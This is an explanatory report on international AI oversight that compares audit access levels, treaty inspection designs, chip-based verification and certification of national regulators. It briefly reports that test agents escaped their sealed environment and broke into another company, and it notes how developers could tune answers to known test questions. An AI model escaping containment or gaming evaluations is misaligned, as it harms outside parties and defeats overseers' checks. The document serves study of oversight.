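# A universal audit interface for global AI oversight: is it feasible across sovereign states and different laws?

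## What a universal audit interface would be

A universal audit interface would be a single agreed way for authorities in many countries to examine the same artificial intelligence (AI) system. The idea mainly concerns frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these models, but people use them almost everywhere. A regulator in Brazil or India may therefore want to check a model whose developer, computers and engineers are all in another country.

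No such route exists as of December 2026. Outside examiners negotiate with each company separately, usually under contracts whose terms stay private. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, which surveys current practice and proposes improvements, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found that the typical outside examiner sees only what an ordinary user sees.

### Three layers

The interface would have a technical layer, a procedural layer and a legal layer. The technical layer is where the examiner connects to the model. It could be an application programming interface (API), which is a defined way for one program to send requests to another, or a secured computer in the company's offices. The procedural layer sets out who tests the model, when and by what criteria, and who sees the result. The legal layer is a right of access, which obliges the company to let the examiner in.

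A company in country A sells access to a model in countries B and C. Regulators in B and C worry that the model could help a novice break into a power station's control system.

Suppose the company gives each regulator a login and they agree on nothing else. B tests for three days with the company's safety filters on, and counts an answer as dangerous only if the attack code runs. C tests for a month with the filters off, and counts any useful hint as dangerous. B declares the model safe and C declares it dangerous, and neither can use the other's results. The company can also close both accounts the day after a bad report.

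Now suppose that B and C agree on a procedure, with the same exercises, model version and scoring, but have no access point. They can test only the public product after its release, when any harm may already have begun. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, explain that this works badly because safety filters can hide what the underlying model can do, and usage limits can keep the number of tests too low for a statistically sound result.

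A legal right alone works little better. If C's parliament grants its regulator "access" to every model on sale, the company can comply by giving the regulator a login to its public chatbot. The European Union (EU) has a milder form of this problem. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not specify what that means, which is partly why Charnock and colleagues wrote their paper.

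The United Kingdom has the opposite gap. Its AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, has skilled testers, tested methods and regular access to models before release, but no legal power to compel that access. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes it as relying on the companies' goodwill. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relays a report in The Telegraph that the White House had blocked British officials from testing advanced American models and then reversed the decision. If this second-hand account is right, company goodwill is not always enough, because a foreign government cut off the access regardless of what the companies were willing to offer.

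### Audit, evaluation and inspection

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. An evaluator might set the model 200 hacking exercises and report that it solved 60. An audit is an independent examination of a system or company against stated criteria, ending in a conclusion that others can rely on. If the company had promised extra safeguards for any model that solves more than 50 of the exercises, the auditor would check whether it kept the promise. As evidence, the auditor would examine the test score, the safeguards and the record of the release decision. An inspection is an examination by a public authority using legal powers, sometimes at the company's premises.

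Not all writers distinguish between these words. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) also uses "audit" for exploratory tests and monitoring, while Brundage and colleagues treat evaluation as one activity within an audit. The distinction matters when countries work together. A country can easily borrow another's test exercises, but it has to trust the auditor to accept a foreign audit, and it has to give up some control over its own territory to admit foreign inspectors.

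Anyone with a login can run an evaluation, including the developer, a university group, a state institute or a research organisation such as METR, which measures how far AI systems can carry out substantial tasks. An audit, however, requires independence. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) separates internal audits, done by a company's own team, from external ones, done by audit firms, standards bodies, researchers, civil society groups or government organisations. Internal audits help a company find its own faults, but outsiders trust them less. In the EU, member states also designate "notified bodies", independent organisations that assess certain high-risk AI systems, such as those for facial recognition. These bodies check particular applications, not the general-purpose models underneath.

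Auditing frontier models is barely a profession yet. Brundage and colleagues call for an accreditation programme, and they count METR's review of a risk report by the AI company Anthropic among the first audits to meet even their lowest grade. So a research group can audit a company with its permission, but only a state has the power to inspect. The state may appoint outside experts to do the technical work.

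### What each level of access can reveal

Black-box access lets the examiner only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. It is the weakest form of access, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least this much, because the outputs are direct evidence of how the system behaves. Documents alone cannot provide this evidence. Black-box tests can reveal dangerous abilities that standard exercises bring out, and safeguards that fail under simple tricks.

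The main weakness of black-box tests is that nobody can try every input. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an examiner who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.905). Cutting that chance to 5% takes roughly 30,000 attempts for a single question. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) add in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a developer who knows the test questions can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. They also object that black-box testers cannot study a model separately from its filters. This objection is somewhat weaker now, because a company can give testers an unfiltered version and still show them only the outputs.

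Grey-box access gives an examiner some of a model's internal information. This commonly includes log-probabilities, which show how likely the model rated each possible next word. An examiner can use them to calculate the chance of a particular dangerous sentence, even if the model never produces it during the test. This helps greatly with rare behaviour, but the examiner still has to think of the sentence first.

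White-box access covers the model's weights, which are the learned numbers that make up the model, and its internal states while it runs. With this access, an examiner can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would shift the output, and use them to search for an input that defeats the safeguards. Fine-tuning, a short round of further training, can show whether the model has kept a harmful skill that its safety training only suppressed. An examiner can also study which internal states accompany deception or a banned topic, though these methods are still immature.

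Full white-box access carries an obvious security risk, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. Casper and colleagues therefore describe "de facto" white-box access, in which examiners run any analysis they like on the company's machines but cannot take the weights away. In their comparison, this permits every technique that full access does, except copying. That is encouraging for a universal interface, since a foreign regulator could examine a model thoroughly without holding a copy. Some security risk remains, and *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study that Google supported, lists stolen credentials, tampering and access that outlasts its purpose among the dangers of letting outsiders in.

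Even white-box access shows an auditor only the model being examined. It cannot show that the company runs a second, riskier model for its own staff, or that managers overrode a warning before release. An auditor needs company records and interviews to find that out. Useful records include training data, internal test results, incident reports, logs of computing use and minutes of release decisions. Interviews help establish whether staff follow the written rules. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) says that an auditor can offer only "limited" assurance below a certain threshold of access, and that without evidence of how a policy operates, the auditor may be able to confirm what it intends but not whether it works.

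Records have their own weakness, which is that the company writes them. Brundage and colleagues build their four grades of audit around this:

- At the lowest grade, a few weeks or months of work with black-box access and some internal documents, the auditor takes most company statements at face value. Such an audit can find glaring faults. The authors put its cost at $300,000 to $600,000.
- The next grade takes months, adds grey-box access and staff interviews, and costs $1 million or more. It can catch negligence and cherry-picked test results, but probably not a hidden training run.
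- The third grade, with white-box access and years of continuous monitoring, should detect most concealment.
- At the top grade, the audit should hold up even against a well-funded effort to cheat. Auditors would need tamper-evident logs, checks on the computer chips themselves and inspections at short notice.

The authors think governments might need the top grade of audit to verify an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China. States that distrust each other would want this grade most, but the authors judged it infeasible in January 2026 and thought it might be ready by late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

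Examiners find less when they have less time, whatever their level of access. Charnock and colleagues treat time as a separate dimension of access, alongside access to the model and to information about it. They note that the UK institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. A week of white-box access may yield less than two months of black-box testing if the examiners spend the week getting their tools to work.

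Researchers do not yet agree on what the terms for levels of access mean. Hurel and colleagues include fine-tuning in grey-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues reserve it for white-box access. Charnock and colleagues classify log-probabilities as grey-box, yet Brundage and colleagues include closely related data in the black-box access of their lowest audit grade. Two countries could sign an agreement on "grey-box access" and expect different things from it, so a common interface would have to list each permitted operation.

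### Public or private auditors

Who should have this deeper access is disputed. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, under public supervision. They argue that governments struggle to hire and retain enough specialists and to keep up with new kinds of model. They also warn against giving one institution too much power over AI, since the state will already have the power to regulate and enforce. Their precedent is financial auditing, where private firms examine the accounts while public authorities set the rules and punish bad work.

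Stein and colleagues would give the state a larger role. They compared nine auditing regimes in high-risk fields, mostly American, and found public bodies more heavily involved where information is sensitive, checking is expensive, risks are uncertain and outsiders could suffer serious harm. In aviation, for example, officials help to design the audit, gather the evidence and judge it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors gather and judge the evidence under official supervision. All these conditions apply strongly to frontier AI, so Stein and colleagues want public bodies directly involved in grey-box and white-box tests. Private firms could do black-box tests and reviews of governance and security.

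Neither case is conclusive. Stein and colleagues compare how regimes divide the work but do not measure which division catches more faults. Many contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that evaluate or audit AI, and would gain from a private market for that work. But their worry about state capacity is well founded. Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that a large jurisdiction may need hundreds of public staff for this work. The EU's evaluation unit has 36 people, according to the headline of Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

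Independence is a problem for both private and public auditors. A private auditor that depends on fees from a few large developers has reason to please them. A public body can come under political pressure. In November 2026 PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House was receiving informal reports from officials at the US government's AI testing centre, nominally an independent division of the Commerce Department. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a version of the same Associated Press story, adds that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. A foreign regulator would have to take this into account when deciding whether to rely on the centre's findings.

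Both camps accept private auditors and want public oversight of them. They disagree mostly about who should handle the model's internals. Under an international arrangement, companies and their home governments may be more willing to admit a private auditor than a foreign state's officials, but only a public authority can compel a company that refuses.

### Who can examine frontier models at the end of 2026

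In the EU, access now has a legal basis. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it request anything from API access to source code and weights. The office started with written questions, sending companies the first formal ones on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

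China also relies on law. Verma and colleagues report that its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, provide for security assessments and inspections of services with significant public influence. Those powers apply to the service a company offers and do not by themselves imply access to a model's internals.

Britain and the United States depend on developers' consent to test AI models. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among the gaps in British oversight. The UK institute still tested 30 models by invitation between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. The American body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (which recent press reports call the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence),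 has voluntary testing agreements with developers. The White House completed a voluntary framework for such tests in August 2026 but has not released it to the public, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

| Who | What they can examine | Basis of access |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | General-purpose models, up to source code and weights | Law: the AI Act, with enforcement powers since August 2026 |
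| UK AI Security Institute | Frontier models, often before release | Invitation: companies may refuse |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Frontier models, often before release | Agreement: voluntary arrangements with developers |
| Chinese authorities | Generative AI services with significant public influence | Law: the Interim Measures of 2023 |
| METR and other private evaluators | Whatever the company opens to them, usually black-box | Invitation: private contracts with each company |

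There are four positions on whether these separate arrangements could become one interface. Some want a single international inspectorate that examines models itself. Others want an international body to certify each country's regulatory system and leave the examining to national regulators. A third group wants supervisors to cooperate through shared standards without a central authority, and sceptics would keep audits national. The choice depends on six disputed questions. The first three are whether states would admit foreign inspectors, as they do for nuclear material; whether countries can rely on one another's regulators, as they do in aviation; and whether auditors can work across borders when secrecy laws differ, a long-standing problem in financial audit. The other three are whether national AI laws require the same evidence, what legally blocks a foreign regulator from examining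 a model, and whether one technical access point can serve many regulators.

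## The case for one international inspectorate

An international inspectorate would be a treaty body with its own inspectors and the right to examine AI developers and data centres in every member country. Supporters often model it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), because IAEA inspectors already visit nuclear sites around the world to check that countries do not divert civilian material to weapons.

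### Why rivals might want a common inspector

The first argument for a single inspectorate is that AI can harm people in countries that never had a chance to regulate it, for example if a model helps a terrorist make a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control. The United Nations (UN) scientific panel on AI warned in June 2026 that the technology could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users", according to *From AI to 'killer robots'*, a page from the UN's information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC). A model can also harm outsiders before it is on sale. August's *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* (2026) recounts how OpenAI's test agents escaped their sealed environment that summer and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company.

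Supporters also argue that states will not slow AI development simply because they trust others to do the same. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that lawmakers in the United States and China appear to have backed away from stricter rules for fear of falling behind. August, a professional AI auditor, agrees that no company or country can risk stopping first, but wants each country to require independent audits under its own law.

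If each side could check on the other, both could be careful with less risk. Baker and colleagues point to the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 as evidence that a bad enough scare can bring even bitter rivals to cooperate fairly quickly. They add that good checks could replace blunter measures. For example, the United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to more than a dozen countries, and could relax some of these limits if it could confirm how buyers used the chips.

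Rival states are badly placed to inspect each other's AI models. An American official who examined a Chinese model closely enough to judge its dangers would also learn how its developer built it. An international inspectorate could see the same secrets but report only whether the developer had followed the rules. Most countries also lack an intelligence service that can monitor a foreign data centre, so without a common inspectorate they would have to rely on what the United States or China told them. Baker and colleagues similarly list as drawbacks of national intelligence that it is more adversarial and that third parties struggle to confirm its findings.

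This last step is less certain than the others. The most detailed treaty text so far, by Scher and colleagues, creates a common body, but they do not expect the United States or China to rely on it.

### Counting chips, checking training, testing models

The detailed designs start from AI chips, the specialised processors that train and run models. Chips are easier to count than software, and few companies make them. Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that many steps in the AI supply chain involve only one to three companies, while each item that nuclear suppliers control has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

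*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes three checks. The first is to find the chips. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. They could start as soon as they had permission to enter. Later, the time a chip takes to respond to signals from servers around the world might show where it is, but anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the response.

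Second, inspectors would check that nobody is using known chips for a forbidden training run. A data centre would keep a register of its work, and inspectors would re-run a sample of that work on computers that both sides trust. The operator would then have to show that the chip time not accounted for was too little for a violation. Inspectors could also limit the cabling. In one version, 128 chips have fast links to each other but only a slow link to the outside, which is enough for answering users' questions but too slow for the chips to be useful in a large training run.

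The third check concerns evaluations. An inspector needs to know that the model being tested is the one the company actually uses, and neither side wants to reveal its secrets to the other. Some chips have a protected area that runs only code both sides have approved, which could help with both problems. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would withstand attacks by a determined state, and they warn that evaluations are still too immature to establish many important properties of a model.

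They conclude that the vast majority of their mechanisms need years of research and development, but that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Early agreement is therefore possible but more demanding, because an inspectorate founded soon would need its most intrusive powers at the start, before it had earned any trust.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues look at projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. One rule they consider is that developers must test each frontier model for help with weapons of mass destruction before wide release. To enforce it, inspectors would have to confirm that the declared model really came from the declared training, and that it got the results the company reported. They would also have to account for the use of every known data centre and rule out hidden ones. Six largely independent methods could help:

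1. Security features inside AI chips would record traces of what the chips do.
2. Network taps would copy the data passing between chips, so that analysts could compare it with the declared work.
3. Sensors would measure power use and similar signals, to show whether the declared work adds up to the total.
4. Whistleblower programmes would encourage staff to report violations.
5. Interviews with staff might expose inconsistent stories.
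6. National intelligence agencies would look for anything the other methods missed.

Any one layer could in principle verify compliance alone, and using several would protect against the failure of any one. But the first three are not ready. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around them until engineers solve a long list of problems, such as confirming that a finished chip matches its published design. The other three could start with little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a small, loyal group of conspirators. The scheme is based on published research and 18 expert interviews, and many of the devices it calls for do not exist yet.

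The layers would work for either a common inspectorate or two rivals checking each other. In both cases, the layers could leak secrets and concentrate power. A chip feature that detects violations might also let somebody switch the chip off, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

### The draft superintelligence agreement

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, drafted a full treaty. It aims to stop anyone from creating AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until they can do so safely. A technical body would coordinate inspections under an executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Either country could veto the technical body's decisions.

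The inspections would cover four things:

- **Chips.** Within 120 days, each country would move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 together in 2025, into declared facilities. It would update its register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.
- **Data centres.** Inspectors would use cameras, power readings and repeat runs of declared work. Where they could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.
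- **Training runs.** The treaty would ban any run above 10^24 operations, the individual arithmetic steps in training. That is below the 3 × 10^24 that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer would hand over its code and data for review and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site.
- **Models.** The technical body could test any model from a declared run, to see whether the limits were still low enough.

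The treaty would also ban research that makes training much more efficient. Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea, but cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, work that needs 16 chips now would need less than one after three years (16 ÷ 27 ≈ 0.6), and counting chips would become pointless. To enforce the ban, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors inside high-risk organisations.

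The division of labour is unusual for an international inspectorate. The technical body would keep the registers, set the methods and receive reports, but the United States and China would each run a separate verification effort with their own intelligence agencies. The technical body would have to give both countries everything it learned. It would have a job of its own only in testing models, where its officials would run the tests and other governments might receive just a summary. That limit conflicts with the duty to share everything, which would cover detailed test results. Negotiators would have to decide which rule prevails before any developer could trust the body with a model.

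Surprise visits have a similar problem. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year, to a team that both it and the accuser had approved. But the council would have to agree unanimously to each visit, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. The other side would then have to rely on its own intelligence and on pressure. As a last resort, the draft would permit sabotage or military strikes against a project that broke the rules.

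Scher and colleagues acknowledge technical gaps. They think intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find, even though the limit they propose is 16. They estimate that chips that support secure remote monitoring are two to five years away.

Even in a declared data centre, inspectors would have little margin for error. By one estimate, 16 H100s would take about two years to reach 10^24 operations, or roughly 280,000 chip-hours. A centre with 10,000 of these chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. A forbidden run would therefore fit into about 4% of the month's capacity, and inspectors would have to account for more than 96% of the chips' time to rule one out.

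They are least sure about inference, the everyday running of a finished model. Checking that nobody is training a new model is much easier than checking that an existing one is not doing dangerous work, such as AI research. In August 2025 they thought the problem could wait, because it was not obvious that existing models could speed up AI research much. AI companies now give their models a growing share of that research, so the problem would arise immediately under an agreement signed today.

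### Do these schemes check the right thing?

Critics object that all of this measures computing power, while regulators care about what a model does. A large model may be harmless, and a small one may be good at hacking. Scher and colleagues partly agree and would prefer to limit abilities directly. They use the amount of computing as a substitute because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

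The objection is fair for only some of the checks. All three designs also provide for tests of the models themselves, and those tests need an audit interface.

| What inspectors check | What they need | Audit interface? |
|---|---|---|
| Number and location of chips | Entry to sites, sales records, cameras | No |
| Size of a training run | Registers of chip use, power readings, code and data to re-run | Partly: secure access to the developer's work, but no tests of the model |
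| Hidden projects | Interviews, whistleblowers, intelligence, surprise visits | No |
| A model's abilities and safeguards | Secure access to the right model, with agreed tests | Yes |

A treaty that made a model's release depend on its test results would need the audit interface's technical, procedural and legal layers, while one that only capped the size of training runs could work without the full interface.

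Chip checks would still be useful in the second case, because a full account of a company's chips might expose an undeclared model. Neither kind of check shows whether the rule itself is good. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors could confirm a model's score on a risk test without knowing whether that score means the model is safe.

### Building it in stages

Few supporters expect states to accept all this at once. Belfield starts with domestic rules requiring companies to assess risks before large training runs and report how they use their data centres. An International AI Agency would then grow in five steps. Governments would run their first evaluations of frontier models, link their testing institutes, agree safeguards at AI summits, monitor compliance and finally try out data centre inspections. The first two steps have largely happened, since several governments now test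 frontier models and ten government members develop common methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The later steps are harder because they require a state to let outsiders judge it.

To persuade states to accept inspectors, Belfield would let a country import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified that country's AI regulation. Much of the agency's work would therefore be checking national regulators rather than models. The incentive would be strong for a country that buys all its chips abroad, but weaker for China, which has its own emerging chip industry. The incentive also depends on frontier training continuing to need vast computing power. Belfield accepts that better algorithms, or training spread across many small sites, would undercut the plan, and that building such institutions could take decades.

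Scher and colleagues sketch a different path, in which the United States and China would first issue a joint declaration, then exchange confidential reports on their most powerful systems and warn each other of major training runs. They would test ways of checking each other's chips before any treaty took effect.

At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a much faster timetable, urging governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The framework would include common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). The next day he asked the Security Council for common methods to "evaluate and verify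 risks", and cited aviation and nuclear energy as industries that had earned trust through accountability (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

None of these reports mentions a plan for international inspectors. Independent oversight could mean a treaty body or national regulators working to shared standards. At the Barbados summit, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, suggested putting pressure on companies by requiring them to accept a set of AI security principles before they could enter a market. In the United States, by contrast, technology executives brought together by President Donald Trump in September signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to hold governments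 to the deadline.

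## The case for certifying national regulators

An international body could leave the examination of AI models to each country and check only whether the country does it properly. Belfield's plan for chip imports already relies on this kind of check. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Trager, Harack and colleagues, develops the idea into a full scheme in which an International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify countries, not companies or models. Certified countries would then restrict their AI trade with uncertified ones.

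The scheme borrows from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international rules against money laundering, and from two United Nations agencies, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and its counterpart for shipping. It excludes military AI because Trager and colleagues expect arms control to take much longer.

### From minimum standards to a certificate

Governments would first agree on minimum standards for risks that all states share, mainly threats to public safety, and leave matters such as privacy to national law. Even a short list of standards has to fit different legal systems. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) shows that some jurisdictions, including France, Germany and Singapore, prohibit AI practices only through outright bans, while others permit them on conditions. A treaty clause written for one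 approach is hard to apply under the other.

Each country would then write the standards into its own law. Trager and colleagues sketch one version with three licences:

- **Models.** A developer would need a licence for any model that takes more than about 10^24 operations to train. It would tell the national regulator beforehand about the data, the training procedure and the hardware. The company or a third party would test the model for risks, and the regulator would control access to it after release.
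- **Companies.** A company that trains large models would have to show that its systems are secure and that it has followed the rules in the past.
- **Data centres.** An operator with more than about 1,000 advanced chips could not rent them to unlicensed companies, and would have to report customers who train frontier models.

The draft superintelligence treaty would ban training above the same 10^24 operations, whereas here the figure only triggers a licence.

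All auditing of models takes place at this national stage, so the IAIO would not normally need access to a model. The scheme is therefore more an alternative to a universal audit interface than a version of one. It could require every regulator to have the same powers over developers at home, but a regulator in Brazil would still have no access to an American model and would have to rely on the IAIO's assurance that the American regulator was competent.

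To certify a country, the IAIO would check that it had adopted the standards in law and could reliably enforce them. Checking enforcement is much harder. In the scorecard in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), jurisdictions reach the top tier on AI agents only if they have rules on permissions, oversight and traceability and have taken some regulatory action. An outsider can establish most of that from public documents. To find out whether a regulator would notice a dangerous model, reviewers would have to read the regulator's case files and question its testers. FATF attempts something similar for money laundering, assessing countries on 11 practical outcomes as well as on their laws.

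Some leading AI countries would probably fail certification today. British and American testers still depend on developers' consent, and the EU has the legal powers but only a small evaluation unit. Countries that could not afford a regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor their companies, while keeping the power to punish them. To do this, the IAIO would need its own access to the companies' models.

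A country that stopped enforcing the standards would lose its certificate. The nearest precedent is FATF's "grey" and "black" lists of countries with weak controls. An intermediate stage like the grey list seems essential, because withdrawing a large economy's certificate outright would disrupt so much trade that the IAIO might never do it.

### Trade as the means of enforcement

Certified countries would allow the import or sale of AI products only if every country in the supply chain had a certificate. They could also refuse to export advanced chips and models to uncertified countries. *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) describes a basic version, in which each country chooses whether to impose these restrictions, and a strong version, in which a country must put them into law to be certified.

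The strong version addresses a common weakness of international agreements. Punishing a rule-breaker also hurts the government that does it, so each government prefers to leave it to another. If the restrictions are already law everywhere, they apply by default, and governments would have to act together to avoid them. But this version is harder to start, and Trager and colleagues accept that if a key market left, others could follow in turn.

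The restrictions are meant to persuade governments that would otherwise see little reason to join. Suppose a country hopes to use lax rules to attract AI developers. Once its main trading partners belong to the scheme, a developer that moves there can no longer sell to them and may not be able to buy chips, so the country would gain more by regulating. Companies also have a reason to support common rules, since one set is cheaper to follow than many. Two of the paper's twelve authors worked at Microsoft.

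FATF's record suggests that this kind of pressure can change laws. The organization has only 65 staff, according to the American think tank CNAS (2022), but Trager and colleagues report that the share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. They concede that trends in money laundering are hard to measure, so the figures show that governments adopted the rules but not whether the rules worked.

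Wagman (2026), in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, also recommends FATF as the model for AI oversight. She once chaired FATF's risk group and argues that FATF changed behaviour without decades of treaty ratification. In her version, expert panels would assess companies as well as states, which brings it closer to direct inspection.

### Sovereignty and secrets

Trager and colleagues think that certification intrudes less than inspection because each country would choose its own legal means of meeting the standards and send its own officials into its companies. No treaty would have to give foreigners the power to enter them. The national regulator would also act as a "firewall" that keeps trade secrets from an international staff drawn from rival countries.

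The firewall also means that other states see less evidence. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expect states checking others to prefer direct verification because it gives them more reliable information. States under scrutiny are likely to prefer an intermediary that can protect their secrets. Harack and colleagues do not favor either approach, although several of them wrote the 2023 proposal. A government that would never admit foreign inspectors might accept certification, but its rivals would learn less than they would from direct inspection.

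Some secrets could still leak when the IAIO sets its standards. The IAIO would have to lower the licensing threshold as training became more efficient, so it would need to know about companies' advances. The United States could recommend a lower threshold without explaining it, much as governments give intelligence to the IAEA without revealing their sources, but other members would have less reason to agree.

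Trade also weakens the claim about sovereignty. A small country that depends on exports may be legally free to refuse certification but unable to bear the loss of trade, so it matters who writes the standards. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving some board seats for the most advanced AI countries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology, while still giving other countries a say.

### A shipment at the border

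Suppose that countries A and D are certified and country B is not. A factory in D makes warehouse robots that run an adapted version of a model that a company in B trained. When 500 of the robots reach a port in A, the customs authority has to decide whether to let them in.

| What customs would have to know | Could it find out at the border? |
|---|---|
| Whether the robots use an AI model | Usually, from the importer's declaration |
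| Which model it is | Sometimes, if the model is stored in the robot and matches a registered copy |
| Where the developer trained it, and whether it started from an older model | No, because the evidence is in the developer's records |
| Whether all the countries involved have certificates | Yes, but only once it knows which countries they are |
| Whether an update will later replace the model | No |

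If the robots send their camera images to a server abroad, customs has no model to examine at the port. If the model is on board, customs could compute a fingerprint of the file and compare it with a register. Harack and colleagues list model registries and fingerprints among possible verification tools. But a simple fingerprint changes whenever anyone alters the weights, and the factory in D has adapted the model, so its fingerprint would no longer match the original's.

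Customs would therefore have to rely on the importer's declaration and on D's regulator. If D is certified, it should have kept B's model out, but an engineer there could have downloaded it without anything passing through a port. A customer in A could also use B's chatbot online, with no shipment for customs to stop.

How serious this is depends on how much the ban covers. Trager and colleagues say in one place that it covers goods that "integrate AI", and in another that it covers goods with any AI "involved in product development". Under the second description, A should turn away a wooden chair if its designer used B's chatbot, though nothing in the chair would show it.

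They acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to adapt. They cite certified timber as a precedent, which also looks the same as uncertified timber. Auditors trace the wood through each company that handles it, and similar records could be used to trace a model. Because the ban covers sales as well as imports, A could also require large sellers to name the models they use and fine them for lying. This could work for well-known models that companies buy from major developers, but it would work badly for freely downloadable models and for AI used only during design.

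### Would trade law allow it?

Aaronson warns in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* that shutting out foreign AI firms or limiting chip exports could breach international norms against trade discrimination. Certification is open to this complaint because it judges a product by where its AI came from.

Trager and colleagues reply that World Trade Organization (WTO) rules permit measures necessary to protect life and health, as long as they are neither arbitrary nor disguised protectionism. The rules also favour technical requirements based on international standards, which the IAIO could supply. A separate exception allows a state to take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests".

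Under the first exception, a WTO panel would weigh how important the goal is, how much the ban contributes to it, how far the ban restricts trade, and whether a milder alternative is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues are confident that the goal is important. They think the other factors depend on the design, and the restrictions would probably pass if they reduced the risks from AI.

That defence is weakened because A cannot detect most goods made with B's models at the border, so B could argue that the ban contributes little. B could also say that A should simply test the models. MacCarthy (2026) makes a similar argument about American policy in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, which calls for mandatory safety tests whatever a model's origin. A could answer that tests of a finished model miss rare dangers and reveal little about how well its developer guards the weights.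 A narrow ban on frontier models would therefore be easier to defend than a ban on everything made with AI.

### If the largest AI powers stay out

The scheme works best on countries that need the members more than the members need them, which is not true of the United States or China. If the United States had no certificate, members would have to give up products that contain American AI, including many that their own companies make. They would also lose much of their power to withhold chips, since Nvidia, the leading designer, is American.

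In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack would start with a few major players and use their markets to draw in the rest. Allies could agree faster and would share secrets more readily, though outsiders might see their standards as less legitimate. Market pressure is a good way to bring in a hesitant mid-sized country, but relying on it to bring in the United States is nearly circular, because the founding group would need a very large market before it could put pressure on a country of that size. Wagman considers an understanding between the United States and China essential, and wants a broader coalition such as the G20 to support it.

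Since 2023 the United States has shown that it can apply such pressure alone. In August 2026 the State Department prepared a letter asking 35 partner countries to stop using Chinese AI, according to *Reuters* (2026), BFM.ru's Russian summary of a Reuters report. Countries that refused would face expulsion from an American-led coalition or limits on their access to American AI. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes how government action in June took two leading American models offline worldwide for 18 days.

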